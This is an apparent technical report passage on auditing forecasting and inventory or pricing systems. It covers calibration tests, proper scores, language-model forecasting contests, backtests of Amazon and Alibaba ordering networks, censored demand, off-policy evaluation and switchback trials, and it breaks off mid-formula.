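A forecaster who knows the truth can also pass a calibration test while hiding some of it. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that the forecaster can pass after merging honest forecasts into their averages, but not after spreading them further apart. Suppose a vendor forecasts whether a shop will sell out and also sells it emergency deliveries, which the shop buys whenever the stated chance is at least 50%. The true chance is 20% in half of the weeks and 80% in the other half. With honest forecasts, the vendor would sell a delivery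 in half of the weeks. If it instead forecast 50% every week, it would be just as well calibrated and would sell a delivery every week.

Proper scores expose both tricks if there is a competent rival to compare with. The honest forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.16 and the merged ones 0.25. For stock levels, the auditor compares the network's pinball loss with the incumbent policy's on the same products and weeks. A direct way to express the result is the skill score:

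skill = 1 − (network's loss / rival's loss)

Zero means no improvement, and a negative number means that the rival was better.

*On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes a related test that Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed for several forecasters at once. Their cross-calibration test groups days by the combination of forecasts given. For example, on days when the rival gave 80% and the vendor gave 50%, it should rain about half the time if the vendor is to pass. Someone who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass whatever the others do. A charlatan tested alongside such a person can pass only in a set of possible worlds that is "small" in a technical sense.

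Beating an incumbent who knows nothing shows little, so the auditor should also compare the network with at least one decent simple method, such as the 90% quantile of the same season's past demand. The network must not have access to these rival forecasts, or it may do well by copying them. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) considers replacing the test with a contract that pays the forecaster according to outcomes. Ideally, informed forecasters accept the contract and ignorant ones refuse it. A retailer could try this by tying part of the vendor's fee to the skill score.

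### Language models against professional forecasters

Language models can also state probabilities, and public contests now score their forecasts against those of skilled people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives bots and a team of ten professional forecasters the same questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It combines the forecasts of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions, and compares the result with the professionals' combined forecasts.

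The score, which is also proper, is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative number means the bots did worse. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means the professionals gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability the bots did. The bots scored −17.7 and −20.0 in the first two quarters of 2025, then −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported −0.26 for summer 2026, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935).

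The summer result doesn't prove that the teams are equal. In spring, with 99 shared questions, the plausible range for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. But a 20-point gap has clearly disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion on a different benchmark in 2026. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

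In spring, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the average scores were nearly level because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Counting only which side was closer more often would have misled an auditor. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer, so good results depended on knowing which bots to rely on. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

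These contests measure calibration and informativeness together, using public questions that get plenty of news coverage. Their results give a company reason to let a language model estimate, say, the chance that a supplier will deliver late. They don't show how good that estimate will be, so the company should check the model's estimates against outcomes on its own questions.

### What a calibration report should contain

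A company could produce a report each quarter. Most of what it needs follows from the ways in which the counts above can mislead:

- Every forecast as the system made it, with a time stamp that proves it came before the outcome. Missing forecasts count as misses, as they do in banking.
- The number of cases and the number of separate weeks they cover, with a margin of error that allows for products whose demand moves together.
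- Expected and observed misses at several levels, such as 50%, 75%, 90% and 95%, and a note of any run of misses close together.
- The same counts by product group, by how far ahead the forecast looked and by size of forecast, using groups chosen before anyone saw the results.
- The pinball loss next to that of the incumbent policy and one simple method.
- An explanation of the largest misses, including promotions that the system could not have known about.
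- The dates of any retraining or recalibration. At the pace Alibaba plans for DeepStock, a year's record covers about eight versions of the network, so it is evidence about the way Alibaba trains networks more than about the one now placing orders.
- The counts that will trigger a review or a return to the incumbent policy, fixed in advance.

With invented numbers, the central table for the 90% level might look like this:

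| Group | Cases | Expected misses | Observed misses | Network's pinball loss | Incumbent's pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine products | 1,600 | 160 | 128 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Promotions | 300 | 30 | 54 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| New products | 100 | 10 | 22 | 15.0 | 12.6 |
| All | 2,000 | 200 | 204 | 6.1 | 7.0 |

The network stocks too much of the routine products and too little of everything else, as the upper rows show, even though the bottom row has almost exactly the right number of misses and a loss 13% below the incumbent's. On promotions the network is badly calibrated but still slightly better than the incumbent, so the company should correct its levels and keep using it. On new products the incumbent does better, so the company should consider giving those orders back to the incumbent, unless the 100 cases all come from one or two unusual weeks.

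## Testing decisions on past data

An order can be bad even if the forecast behind it was accurate. If umbrellas take three weeks to arrive, a perfect forecast of next week's demand is no help with today's order. The method used to turn a forecast into an order quantity also matters. In a test at Amazon, one ordering rule earned 65% of the profit possible with perfect foresight, and a version with its target rescaled to allow for delivery times earned 74%.

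A company can judge decisions, and not just forecasts, by replaying a policy on past data to estimate how it would have done. This is called a backtest, though banks use that word in a different sense.

### Replaying a policy on history

The Amazon test comes from Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, who turned the company's own records into a simulator. They had weekly data on 80,000 products from April 2017 to August 2019. They trained their networks on the first 104 weeks and tested them on the last 19. The replay goes like this:

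1. For each product and week, take the demand *D*, the selling price *p*, the purchase cost *c* and the supplier's lead time from the records.
2. Assume that none of these would have changed if the company had ordered a different amount.
3. Choose an opening stock.
4. Each week, give the policy only the information available by then, and note its order *a*.
5. Add the shipments that arrive that week to the stock *I*. Sales are the smaller of *D* and *I*, and unsold units carry over.
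6. Calculate the week's profit as *p* × sales − *c* × *a*. Add up the weeks and products, counting later weeks slightly less.

Suppose an umbrella sells for 20, costs 8 and arrives a week after the order. A policy starts with 50 in stock:

| Week | Stock after arrivals | Recorded demand | Sales | New order | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 320 |
| 2 | 70 | 90 | 70 | 80 | 760 |
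| 3 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 840 |

The total is 1,920. An analyst can test any other policy on the same three weeks, because once demand is fixed, everything else can be calculated. Madeka and colleagues also used these calculations to train a network. Their method, direct backpropagation, computes how a small change to each of the network's weights would change the total profit, then adjusts the weights to increase it.

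The policy in the example ends with 30 umbrellas on the shelf and 20 on the way, which cost 400 and have earned nothing, so the test needs a rule for valuing them. Madeka and colleagues counted leftover stock as worthless and found that valuing it differently made little difference. The opening stock mattered much more. The table gives each policy's profit as a percentage of what an "oracle" policy, given all future demand, prices and lead times in advance, would have earned.

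| Policy | Starting with no stock | Starting with the actual stock | Starting with the newsvendor rule's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor rule | 29.3 | 61.6 | 65.5 |
| Newsvendor rule rescaled for delivery times | 47.4 | 71.2 | 74.3 |
| Network trained by random search | 55.9 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Network trained by direct backpropagation | 58.4 | 74.1 | 79.3 |

The last network earned twice as much as the newsvendor rule when the warehouse started empty. It earned about 20% more from the other two starting points, and with the actual stock it came second to the network trained by random search. Madeka and colleagues put the gain at 23% for the last column, although the figures in their table imply 21%. A vendor who could choose the opening stock after seeing the results could report a gain of anything from 20% to 100%.

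### When the decision changes what it is tested on

The test depends on the assumption in step 2, which is reasonable for most stock orders but has exceptions. An online shop with stock near the customer can promise faster delivery, which brings more orders. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) accounts for this by replaying customers' visits to product pages and estimating how many would have bought given the stock that the new policy would have held nearby. A very large order may also earn a bulk discount, which the Amazon simulator leaves out, or may be more than the supplier has.

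The assumption about selling prices is also specific to the company. Madeka and colleagues treat prices as outside the policy's control because the retailer matches its competitors' prices. That assumption fails for a shop that marks down excess stock. There, a large order in May leads to a lower price in July, so the recorded July demand is the wrong demand to replay.

For a pricing policy the assumption fails completely, because the price itself changes demand. Pricing needs a different method, described below.

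### Demand that nobody recorded

Even for stock orders, the record usually contains sales instead of demand. The two are the same until a product sells out, and any demand after that is unrecorded, or "censored". Suppose the current policy stocked 100 umbrellas each week, and an analyst wants to know how a policy that stocks 150 would have done. For weeks when all 100 sold, the analyst can't tell from the sales record how many more customers would have bought.

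| Week | True demand | Recorded sales | What the new policy would have sold | What a replay of recorded sales gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 140 | 100 | 140 | 100 |
| 5 | 170 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Total | 550 | 440 | 530 | 440 |

The new policy would have sold 90 more umbrellas than the old one. If the analyst treats past sales as demand, the new policy sells no more than the old policy in the replay, and it looks worse because the company also has to store the extra stock. This error always favors policies that order no more than the old one did. A network trained on such a replay would learn the same bias.

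Online retailers can estimate the missing demand because people keep looking at products that have sold out. Madeka and colleagues use

estimated demand = recorded sales + conversion rate × page views while out of stock

If 700 people viewed the umbrella while it was available and 70 bought one, the conversion rate is 10%. If another 300 viewed it after it sold out, estimated demand is 70 + 0.1 × 300 = 100. This assumes that the later visitors were as likely to buy as the earlier ones. The estimate would be too high if the 300 included the same person counted each day they checked. Alibaba's estimates use the time when a product ran out, so they don't require page views, but they require demand to be steady over the day.

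A shop with neither kind of data can use a method that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958 for survival data. Suppose the shop stocked 100 umbrellas in ten weeks and 150 in another ten:

- With 100 in stock, it sold out in four weeks.
- With 150 in stock, it sold fewer than 100 in five weeks, between 100 and 150 in three, and sold out in two.

We can tell whether demand went above 100 in all 20 weeks, and it did in nine (45%). We can tell whether it also went above 150 only in the five of those nine weeks that had 150 in stock, and it did in two (40%). The estimated chance of demand above 150 is therefore 0.45 × 0.40 = 18%. An analyst who treated sales as demand would put the chance at 10%, because sales reached 150 in only two of the 20 weeks.

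Neither figure shows how far above 150 demand went. As *Towards Optimal Inventory Control under Censored Demand* (2026) explains, censored data are informative only about the range of demand that past stock levels covered. More data of the same kind doesn't help. In *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026) calculated the worst-case regret of several ordering rules, which is the average extra cost of using a rule instead of the best possible order when demand follows the least favorable pattern. With the Kaplan-Meier method, regret stopped falling after a few tens of observations.

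Deliberately overstocking now and then did help. With 50 observations, replacing a single censored one with an observation where the shop had enough stock to meet all the demand cut the worst-case regret by about 23.5%. Replacing five cut it by about 61%. With those five and a better ordering rule that Kumar and Mouchtaki designed, regret was only about 5% above the best achievable with all 50 demands fully visible. A company that expects to audit a network that places larger orders than its buyers did could therefore overstock a few products in a few weeks beforehand and accept some unsold umbrellas. Without those weeks, a backtest of any larger order relies on a guess about how much more the shop would have sold if it hadn't run out.

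### Comparing simulators with live trials

A simulator also has to reproduce what suppliers do. Madeka and colleagues assumed that each order arrived complete and in one delivery, with no minimum quantity. They warn that their results may not carry over if such assumptions are systematically wrong. For example, if suppliers often send less than the company orders, a policy that always orders too much could do better in reality than in the simulator.

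In *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2024) modeled how much of an order arrives and when, rather than assuming it. At the retailer they studied, an order for 100 units might bring only 75, in several shipments over several weeks. The company's systems also rounded orders to full cases or up to the supplier's minimum before sending them. The researchers trained a neural network on purchase orders for 250,000 products to generate plausible sequences of deliveries for an order of a given size. Some suppliers delivered nearly everything regardless of order size, while others delivered a smaller share of larger orders.

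They then trained one policy in a simulator where each order arrived in a single complete delivery, and a second in a simulator with modeled arrivals. In a backtest with modeled arrivals, the first policy earned 9.6% more than a newsvendor rule, and the second earned 17.8% more. The second policy had an advantage because it was tested in the simulator it had trained in.

Three live trials compared the networks with the company's existing policy. Each lasted several months and covered thousands of products. Trial 1 used the policy trained on complete deliveries, and the other two used the policy trained on modeled arrivals.

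| Change compared with the existing policy | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit as the simulator defines it | No significant change | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Stock held | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Quantity ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | No significant change |
| Sales | No significant change | +3.4% | +1.8% |

Andaz and colleagues tested both simulators directly by running them on the same data as Trial 1 and comparing the simulated effect on stock with the measured one. The simulator with modeled arrivals reproduced the effect better, and the measured value lay within its confidence interval. This is good evidence that modeling suppliers more realistically makes a simulator more trustworthy. But the comparison covers only stock in one trial, and nobody reported a similar match for profit.

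The profit figures are less encouraging. The network in Trial 1 had beaten the newsvendor rule by more than 20% in the original backtest, but it made no detectable difference to profit in live use. It did reduce stock without losing revenue, by 12% (give or take 6) in Madeka and colleagues' account of the same trial. In Trials 2 and 3, live gains were about 3%, after a backtest gain of 17.8%. Part of the gap may be because the live comparison was with the existing policy, which was more sophisticated than a textbook newsvendor rule. An auditor should also ask how the network in Trial 1 could order 31% more, sell no more and still hold less stock. Suppliers may not have sent everything it ordered, in which case its orders were a poor guide to what it was doing.

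In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) checked a simulator at Amazon against two completed deployments. The first was randomized and ran for a year with about 20,000 products, and the second ran later for three months with about 100,000. Each week they started the simulator from the real stock and gave it the real demand and lead times. Its estimate of the total volume arriving at the warehouses was off by 13% on average in the first deployment and 12% in the second.

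In the first deployment, the simulator matched individual products' sales and stock much better than their orders. Simulated sales accounted for 92% of the variation in real sales, and simulated stock for 81%. Simulated orders accounted for only 24%, and real orders were about 70% as large as simulated ones. The match for sales is less impressive because the simulator replays real demand. A company could rely on this simulator to plan warehouse capacity, but not to check whether 120 umbrellas was the right order.

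A forecaster trained on simulations of a new policy can be more accurate than one trained on real records from earlier policies, even if the simulator is imperfect. Wang and colleagues trained one of each to predict incoming volume. The forecaster trained on simulations was more accurate in both deployments, by 1 to 3 percentage points in one and 12 to 19 in the other.

Like Amazon, JD.com uses replay. *ORPR* (2025) describes a simulator there that includes varying lead times and minimum orders. The simulator also counts a sale as lost if the warehouses serving a region are empty, even when there is stock elsewhere.

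### Estimating the effect of a price from old prices

When a decision changes the outcome, past data contain only the outcome of the decision that was made, so the analyst must look for cases where the old policy made the same decision the new one would. Estimating a new policy's results from decisions made under an old one is called off-policy evaluation. Its basic tool is inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the probability that the old policy took a particular action.

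Suppose a shop has records of 1,000 product-weeks, and in 200 of them, chosen at random, it gave a 30% discount. An analyst wants to estimate the average profit per product-week if the shop always gave the discount. Each product-week had a 1 in 5 chance of a discount, so each discounted one represents itself and four similar ones without a discount. The analyst therefore multiplies the profit from each discounted product-week by 5, counts the others as zero, and divides the total by 1,000.

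In this simple case, the result is about the same as the average profit of the 200 discounted weeks. Weighting becomes important when the chance of a discount varies. Suppose the shop discounted slow sellers more often:

| Products | Product-weeks | Chance of discount | Discounted weeks | Average profit with discount | Average profit without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sellers | 500 | 30% | 150 | 10 | 5 |
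| Fast sellers | 500 | 10% | 50 | 50 | 45 |

The discount raises profit by 5 for both kinds of product. Yet the discounted weeks earned 20 on average and the others 27.5, so a simple comparison suggests that discounts lose money. The mistake comes from comparing mostly slow sellers with mostly fast ones. With weights of 1/0.3 for slow sellers and 1/0.1 for fast ones, always giving the discount is worth

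(150 × 10 / 0.3 + 50 × 50 / 0.1) / 1,000 = 30

and the same calculation for never giving it yields 25. Both are correct.

The general argument is short. Write *b*(*a* | *x*) for the probability that the old policy takes action *a* in situation *x*, π(*a* | *x*) for the same probability under the new policy, and *R* for the profit. Give each recorded case the weight π(*a* | *x*) / *b*(*a* | *x*). The expected weighted profit in situation *x* is then

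sum over *a* of *b*(*a* | *x*) × [π(*a* | *x*) / *b*(*a* | *x*)] × E[*R* | *x*, *a*] = sum over *a* of π(*a* | *x*) × E[*R* | *x*, *a*]

The old probabilities cancel, leaving the expected profit of the new policy. The method requires knowing only which action the new policy would choose in each recorded situation, not how the policy works, so it suits a network that provides no explanation for its choices.

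The cancellation requires *b* to be above zero wherever π is. If the shop never gave a 50% discount, there are no cases to weight, and the formula divides by zero. Many incumbent policies are fixed rules that always choose the same action in the same situation, so their records contain no useful variation. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) finds that methods relying on chance variation are severely biased for such records. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) reports the same difficulty in a pricing pilot that introduced new prices. The analysts had to drop the weighting and rely on a model of demand. To limit the damage, they kept prices close to past ones overall and retrained the model every week, so that the new prices gradually entered the record.

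The old probabilities also have to be right, which is hard to ensure when past decisions relied on tacit knowledge. Suppose an experienced manager discounted umbrellas whenever the week felt slow, for reasons they could not have written down. Discounted weeks would have been worse than average even without the discount, and weighting by recorded features cannot correct for that because the manager's feeling was never recorded. Discounts assigned at random with a known probability don't have this problem.

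Small probabilities can make the estimate unreliable even when they are well above zero. If the shop gave the discount in one week out of 500, each such week counts 500 times, and one lucky week can decide the result. Analysts measure this problem with the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The 200 discounted weeks count as 200 in the first example but as 150 in the second, where the weights are unequal.

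### Repairs to the weighting method

One common repair divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases, which accepts a small bias in exchange for a steadier estimate. Another, the doubly robust estimator, starts from a model of demand and uses the weights only to correct it:

estimate = average of [model's prediction for the new policy + weight × (actual profit − model's prediction for the action taken)]

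Suppose the model predicts a profit of 28 for every discounted week, and the 200 weeks with a real discount earned 2 more than that on average. With weights of 5, the correction adds 200 × 5 × 2 / 1,000 = 2, which brings the estimate to 30. This estimate is right on average if either the model or the probabilities are right, but it can still be very imprecise. In a simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the estimator had no detectable bias when only the probabilities were wrong, but its typical error was more than eight times as large as when both were right.

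Long sequences of decisions are much harder to test. If a new policy gives the discount every week for ten weeks, and the old one gave it with a 1 in 5 chance each week, only about one product history in 10 million matches. The survey illustrates this with a simulated shop that offers one of six discounts to each of 40 customers in a row. Customers get used to discounts, so each offer affects later sales. Analysts had to rank six pricing policies using 500 such sequences with completely random discounts. For the best policy, which was to charge full price, the 500 sequences gave about as much information as 1.5 sequences from that policy. The doubly robust ranking had a correlation of only 0.05 with the true one, where 1 would be perfect.

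Random discounts alone were not enough because customers who receive them never go long without one. Records from a mixture of seven past policies worked better. With those records, an estimate based on a demand model reached a correlation of 0.70. A retailer that has changed its pricing approach several times may therefore have more useful records than one that ran a single careful experiment, provided it recorded when it used each approach.

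Companies can also plan for later evaluation when they collect data. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) works out what probability to give each option so that future estimates are as accurate as possible, even if the company doesn't yet know which policies it will test. This choice greatly affects how much data is needed for a given precision. *Off-Policy Learning with Limited Supply* (2026) adds that the log should record the stock at each decision, because a shop can't offer an item that has sold out.

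Off-policy evaluation is spreading to new fields. For example, *Insurance Pricing Optimization via Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) applies it to premiums. The most defensible use of the method is probably the one in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Counterfactual Methods in Dynamic Auction Environments* (2025), where analysts shortlist payment policies with it before a live test, then check the estimates against the live data.

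### Leakage, lucky winners and calm periods

Three faults can make a backtest look good even if the simulator and the weights are sound.

Leakage happens when information from the future reaches the policy, usually in subtle ways. An analyst may fill a gap in the data with the average of the weeks before and after it, calculate a product's typical demand from the whole period, or test only products that the shop still sells, which leaves out those that failed. Madeka and colleagues filled gaps only with earlier values and scaled each order by the average demand of preceding weeks. Language models add another source of leakage, because a model trained on text up to 2026 may already contain information about the weather, fashions and shortages of 2024 when it is tested on that year. An auditor can use the oracle's profit as a rough check for leakage. The best networks at Amazon reached 79%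 of it, so a vendor who reports 98% on similar products has probably let future information into the test.

The second fault is choosing the best of many backtests. Suppose a vendor tries several versions of a network, none of them better than the incumbent, and luck typically shifts each result by about 2 percentage points. The best of 10 independent versions will show an average gain of about 3 points, the best of 100 about 5, and the best of 1,000 about 6.5. David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado have warned about this in finance, where it is easy to test thousands of trading strategies on the same price history. They propose reducing a strategy's reported performance according to how many strategies were tried.

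A theorem by Madeka and colleagues gives a similar warning for inventory. With *K* policies, *n* products and *T* weeks, and a range *B* between the highest and lowest possible weekly profit, all *K* backtests are within

*B* × *T* × √( log(2*K* / δ) / (2*n*) )

of the true average profit per product, with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = 5%, going from one policy to 1,000 widens the margin by about 70%, and it takes nearly three times as many products to narrow it again. That is a modest price, but the theorem assumes that products are independent. Umbrellas and raincoats are not, so the real margin is wider.

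*K* should include every version that anyone tried and dropped, as well as choices about the test. With four policies and three opening stocks, the Amazon table has 12 results to pick from. Training also searches a vast number of policies, and it will find any that do well only because of an error in the simulator, so a good result in the simulator used for training is weak evidence.

The third fault is a test period in which nothing went wrong. The 19 test weeks in *Deep Inventory Management* ended in August 2019, so they included no Christmas season. Andaz and colleagues tested on February 2019 to February 2020, just before the pandemic disrupted supply chains. During the pandemic, Alibaba's earlier learning system had to deal mainly with suppliers who could fill only part of an order, a problem that a simulator assuming complete deliveries would not have revealed.

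Adding the spring of 2020 to the test helps, but it is still only one crisis, even if the data covers many products. Analysts can also alter the record, for example by doubling every lead time or halving every delivery. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing* (2026) does this more systematically, estimating how a pricing policy would perform under the worst conditions within a chosen distance of those in the data. Someone still has to choose that distance, and it is hard to tell from past data how bad the next crisis will be.

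### A protocol for backtests

An auditor can guard against most of these problems by agreeing on the following with the company before anyone runs the test:

1. **Seal the test period.** It should come after all the training data and cover at least a full year. Someone outside the development team holds the data and runs the final test once. Alibaba's published test period, February to April 2025, came after the training data, but three months are too few to include every season.
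2. **Replay the incumbent first.** The simulated stock, orders and sales should match what really happened under the old policy. If they don't, there is no reason to believe the simulator about a new one.
3. **Fix the measures in writing.** These include the profit formula, the opening stock, the value of leftover stock, the way of filling in censored demand and the product groups to report separately.
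4. **Record every trial.** The log should list each version tested, including abandoned ones, with its date and result. Alibaba's published count of ten training runs per method, for example, lets a reader judge how much of the difference could be luck.
5. **Report how much rests on guesses.** For stock orders, give the share of simulated sales that come from estimated demand. For prices, give the effective sample size and the share of the new policy's decisions that the old one never tried.
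6. **Include bad weeks.** Use a real crisis if the records contain one, and altered records if they don't.
7. **Write down a prediction.** Before any live trial, the company should state the change in stock, sales and profit that the simulator predicts, so that the trial tests the simulator along with the policy.

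## Testing decisions in live operation

A replay assumes that suppliers and customers would have behaved much as they did in the records. A live trial shows how they respond to the new policy's decisions, but the company still has to estimate what would have happened without it. The most reliable way is a randomized trial, in which the company randomly assigns each product to either the new policy or the existing one over the same weeks. Rain, holidays and competitors' sales then affect both groups alike. With enough products, the groups also match on unrecorded factors, such as the manager's hunches that made past discounts hard to evaluate.

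### Choosing what to randomize

The company can assign policies to products, stores, regions, time slots or customers. Smaller units give more precise results because there are more of them. A chain with 40 stores that randomizes by store has 40 units, even if each store sells 10,000 products. But smaller units are more likely to affect one another.

| Unit | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
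| Product | Very many units | Products compete for shoppers, trucks and shelf space |
| Store | Products in a store stay together | Few units, and nearby stores share shoppers |
| Region | Keeps most shoppers and vehicles on one side | Fewer units still, and regions differ |
| Time slot | Everything in one place gets the same policy | One slot's decisions affect the next |
| Customer | Very many units | Unequal prices for the same product |

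Trials of stock-ordering systems often assign each product at each location to either the new system or the old one. *ORPR* describes a 30-day trial at JD.com in September 2025 in which the new policy ordered for some pairs of product and distribution center and the existing algorithm ordered for the rest. For emailed discounts, it is natural to assign customers instead. *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (2025) reports a trial that split more than 20 million customers evenly at random, in which the new discount algorithm raised average revenue per customer by 4.5%. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) explains that the fashion retailer Zalando randomized products rather than customers because many companies don't want to show shoppers different prices for the same item.

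### When the two groups affect each other

Interference occurs when the policy applied to one unit changes the results of another. Suppose a shop sells two nearly identical umbrellas, 100 a week of each, at a price of 20. As a trial, it cuts the price of one to 18. Sales of the cheaper umbrella rise to 140 and sales of the other fall to 70, because some shoppers switch. Weekly revenue is 2,520 for the discounted umbrella and 1,400 for the other, so the discount seems to raise revenue. But if the shop discounts both, each sells 110 and brings in 1,980, less than the 2,000 each earned at the original price. *Price Experimentation and Interference* (2023) shows that this effect can give an estimate the wrong sign.

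Airbnb measured interference, which occurs when changing one listing's price affects bookings of others, by testing the same price changes in two ways. It randomized some listings individually and others in clusters of similar listings. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) reports that interference accounted for at least 32.6% of the estimated effect in one such experiment. Another experiment also suggested interference, but its results were too imprecise to be conclusive. Clustering keeps similar listings on the same pricing policy but leaves fewer units to randomize.

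Interference can be as large as the effect a company is trying to measure. *Learning Deployable Causal Action Geometry under Temporal Non-Stationarity* (2026) reports that purchases rose by 1.70% and the value of goods sold by 1.16% in a trial of a pricing policy on about 280,000 items in March and April 2026. With gains of that size, an auditor should find out how many of the extra purchases replaced purchases of items still on the old policy.

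Products can also interfere with each other by sharing space. Suppose two products share room for 200 units, and customers want 120 of each. The old policy stocks 80 of each, and all 160 sell. The new policy calls for 120 of each, but only 100 of each fit, so 200 sell. The true gain is 20 per product. In a trial with one product on each policy, the 120 units of one and the 80 of the other all fit, so the measured gain is 40 per product.

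### Alternating policies over time

A switchback design avoids this by giving everything in one place the same policy and switching between policies over time, preferably at random. Researchers used this design in the 1930s and 1940s to compare diets for dairy cows by alternating each cow's diet. Its weakness is carryover, which means that the result in one period depends partly on the policy used in the period before.

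The food-delivery company DoorDash tested a network that adjusts its dispatch software, which matches orders with couriers about every 20 seconds. For each store, the network decides how much the software should favor speed over batching, which means giving one courier several orders. Neighboring stores share couriers, so testing different policies at those stores would have contaminated the results. DoorDash therefore used a switchback test, in which it randomly assigned each region to the network or the old fixed setting every two hours. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes the trial, which ran for two weeks in about 4,000 regions.

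The share of batched orders rose by about 0.5 percentage points, from 47.5%. Neither delivery times nor the share of very late deliveries changed detectably. Courier time per delivery, about 19 minutes before the change, fell by 1.3 seconds after a standard adjustment that uses data from before the trial. Without the adjustment, the drop was 3.2 seconds, so the company should choose the method of adjustment before it sees the results.

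*Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (Xiong and Chin, 2024) shows that switching less often reduces the bias from carryover but generally makes the estimate less precise. Using earlier data from a ride-sharing platform, Xiong and Chin found a schedule that cut the mean squared error by 33% compared with the platform's usual one. Discarding a "burn-in" period after each switch can also reduce carryover bias. Without a burn-in period, according to *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022), the error in a single series shrinks no faster than the cube root of the trial's length grows, so halving the error takes a trial at least eight times as long, compared with four times for ordinary sampling.

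For stock orders, a burn-in period might have to last weeks, because goods take days to arrive and then sit on the shelf. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control*, advise caution about using switchbacks there at all. Suppose the new policy leaves five more unsold umbrellas per period than the old one, and each costs 8. The trial charges the 40 to the period in which they were ordered and counts them as free stock in the next period, which may be under either policy. It therefore understates the new policy's profit by 40 per period.

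The direction of the error depends on how the new policy's forecasts differ from the old ones:

| Change in the forecasts | Randomizing products | Switchback |
|---|---|---|
| They used to be too low and are now closer | Gain looks too large if space is tight | Gain usually looks too small |
| Same average, but smaller errors | About right with many products | Gain looks too large |

These results come from a simplified model in which orders arrive at once, but simulations using sales records from 898 shops showed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues recommend randomizing by product when there is plenty of space. When space is tight and the two policies' forecasts have different averages, they suggest randomizing each product again each period.

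Price switchbacks can also mislead because shoppers may wait for the discount. *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (Wu, Johari and colleagues, 2024) models this problem. Suppose a permanent cut from 20 to 19 would bring ten more sales a day. The shop instead tosses a coin each morning to set the price, and shoppers value a bargain tomorrow half as much as one today. Some shoppers who arrive when the price is 20 will wait for 19. If the shop counts only people who buy on the day they arrive, it sees 15 more sales a day at 19 than at 20, instead of ten. If it also counts those who come back later, the difference is 30.

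Adding a third price corrects this. With only two, shoppers who are sensitive to price look the same as shoppers who are patient, however much data the shop collects. Suppose the shop charges 18 on a quarter of days, 19 on another quarter and 20 on the rest. Same-day sales differ by 12.5 between 18 and 19, and by 15 between 19 and 20. The second gap is 2.5 larger because shoppers who see 20 have two discounts to wait for. Subtracting that 2.5 from the first gap gives the right answer, 10.

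### DeepStock's pilot

Alibaba published three results from its rollout of DeepStock, and none came from a randomized trial.

| Evidence | Compared with | Result | Main doubt | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024: pilot on 10% of international SKUs | The other 90%, before and after | Turnover time down 9.53 days, stockout rate down 0.83% | Alibaba picked SKUs that were doing badly | Weak |
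| April 2025: rollout to all international and 87% of domestic SKUs | A simulation of the incumbent | Turnover time down 1 day (international) and 2 days (domestic), no distinguishable change in stockouts | Errors in the simulation | Moderate |
| July–August 2025: international SKUs | The same months of 2024 | Turnover time down 20% | Everything else that changed in a year | Very weak |

The pilot used difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels:

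effect = (pilot group after − pilot group before) − (other group after − other group before)

Suppose the pilot products went from 60 days to 48 while the others went from 40 to 38. The pilot group improved by 12 days, but 2 of those days probably reflect something that helped all the products, so the estimated effect is 10 days. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the new policy, an assumption economists call parallel trends. The method is useful when a company can't randomize. For example, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that researchers testing Tmall's pricing networks could not show customers different prices at random, so they compared each product's change with that of similar products.

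In DeepStock's case, the assumption is doubtful because Alibaba chose pilot products that Xie and colleagues call "cherry-picked to be problematic". A product can be among the worst because of a lasting problem, such as an unreliable supplier, or because of bad luck, such as a late shipment or a failed promotion. Bad luck usually doesn't repeat, so the worst group tends to improve even without intervention, an effect called regression to the mean.

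The effect can be very large. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, followed chronically ill members of a health plan for two years in which no program was trying to reduce their costs. The most expensive fifth cost roughly $20,000 to $27,000 each in the first year, depending on the disease, and $7,000 to $10,000 in the second. For data that follow a bell curve, the expected improvement is

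*C* × σ × (1 − ρ)

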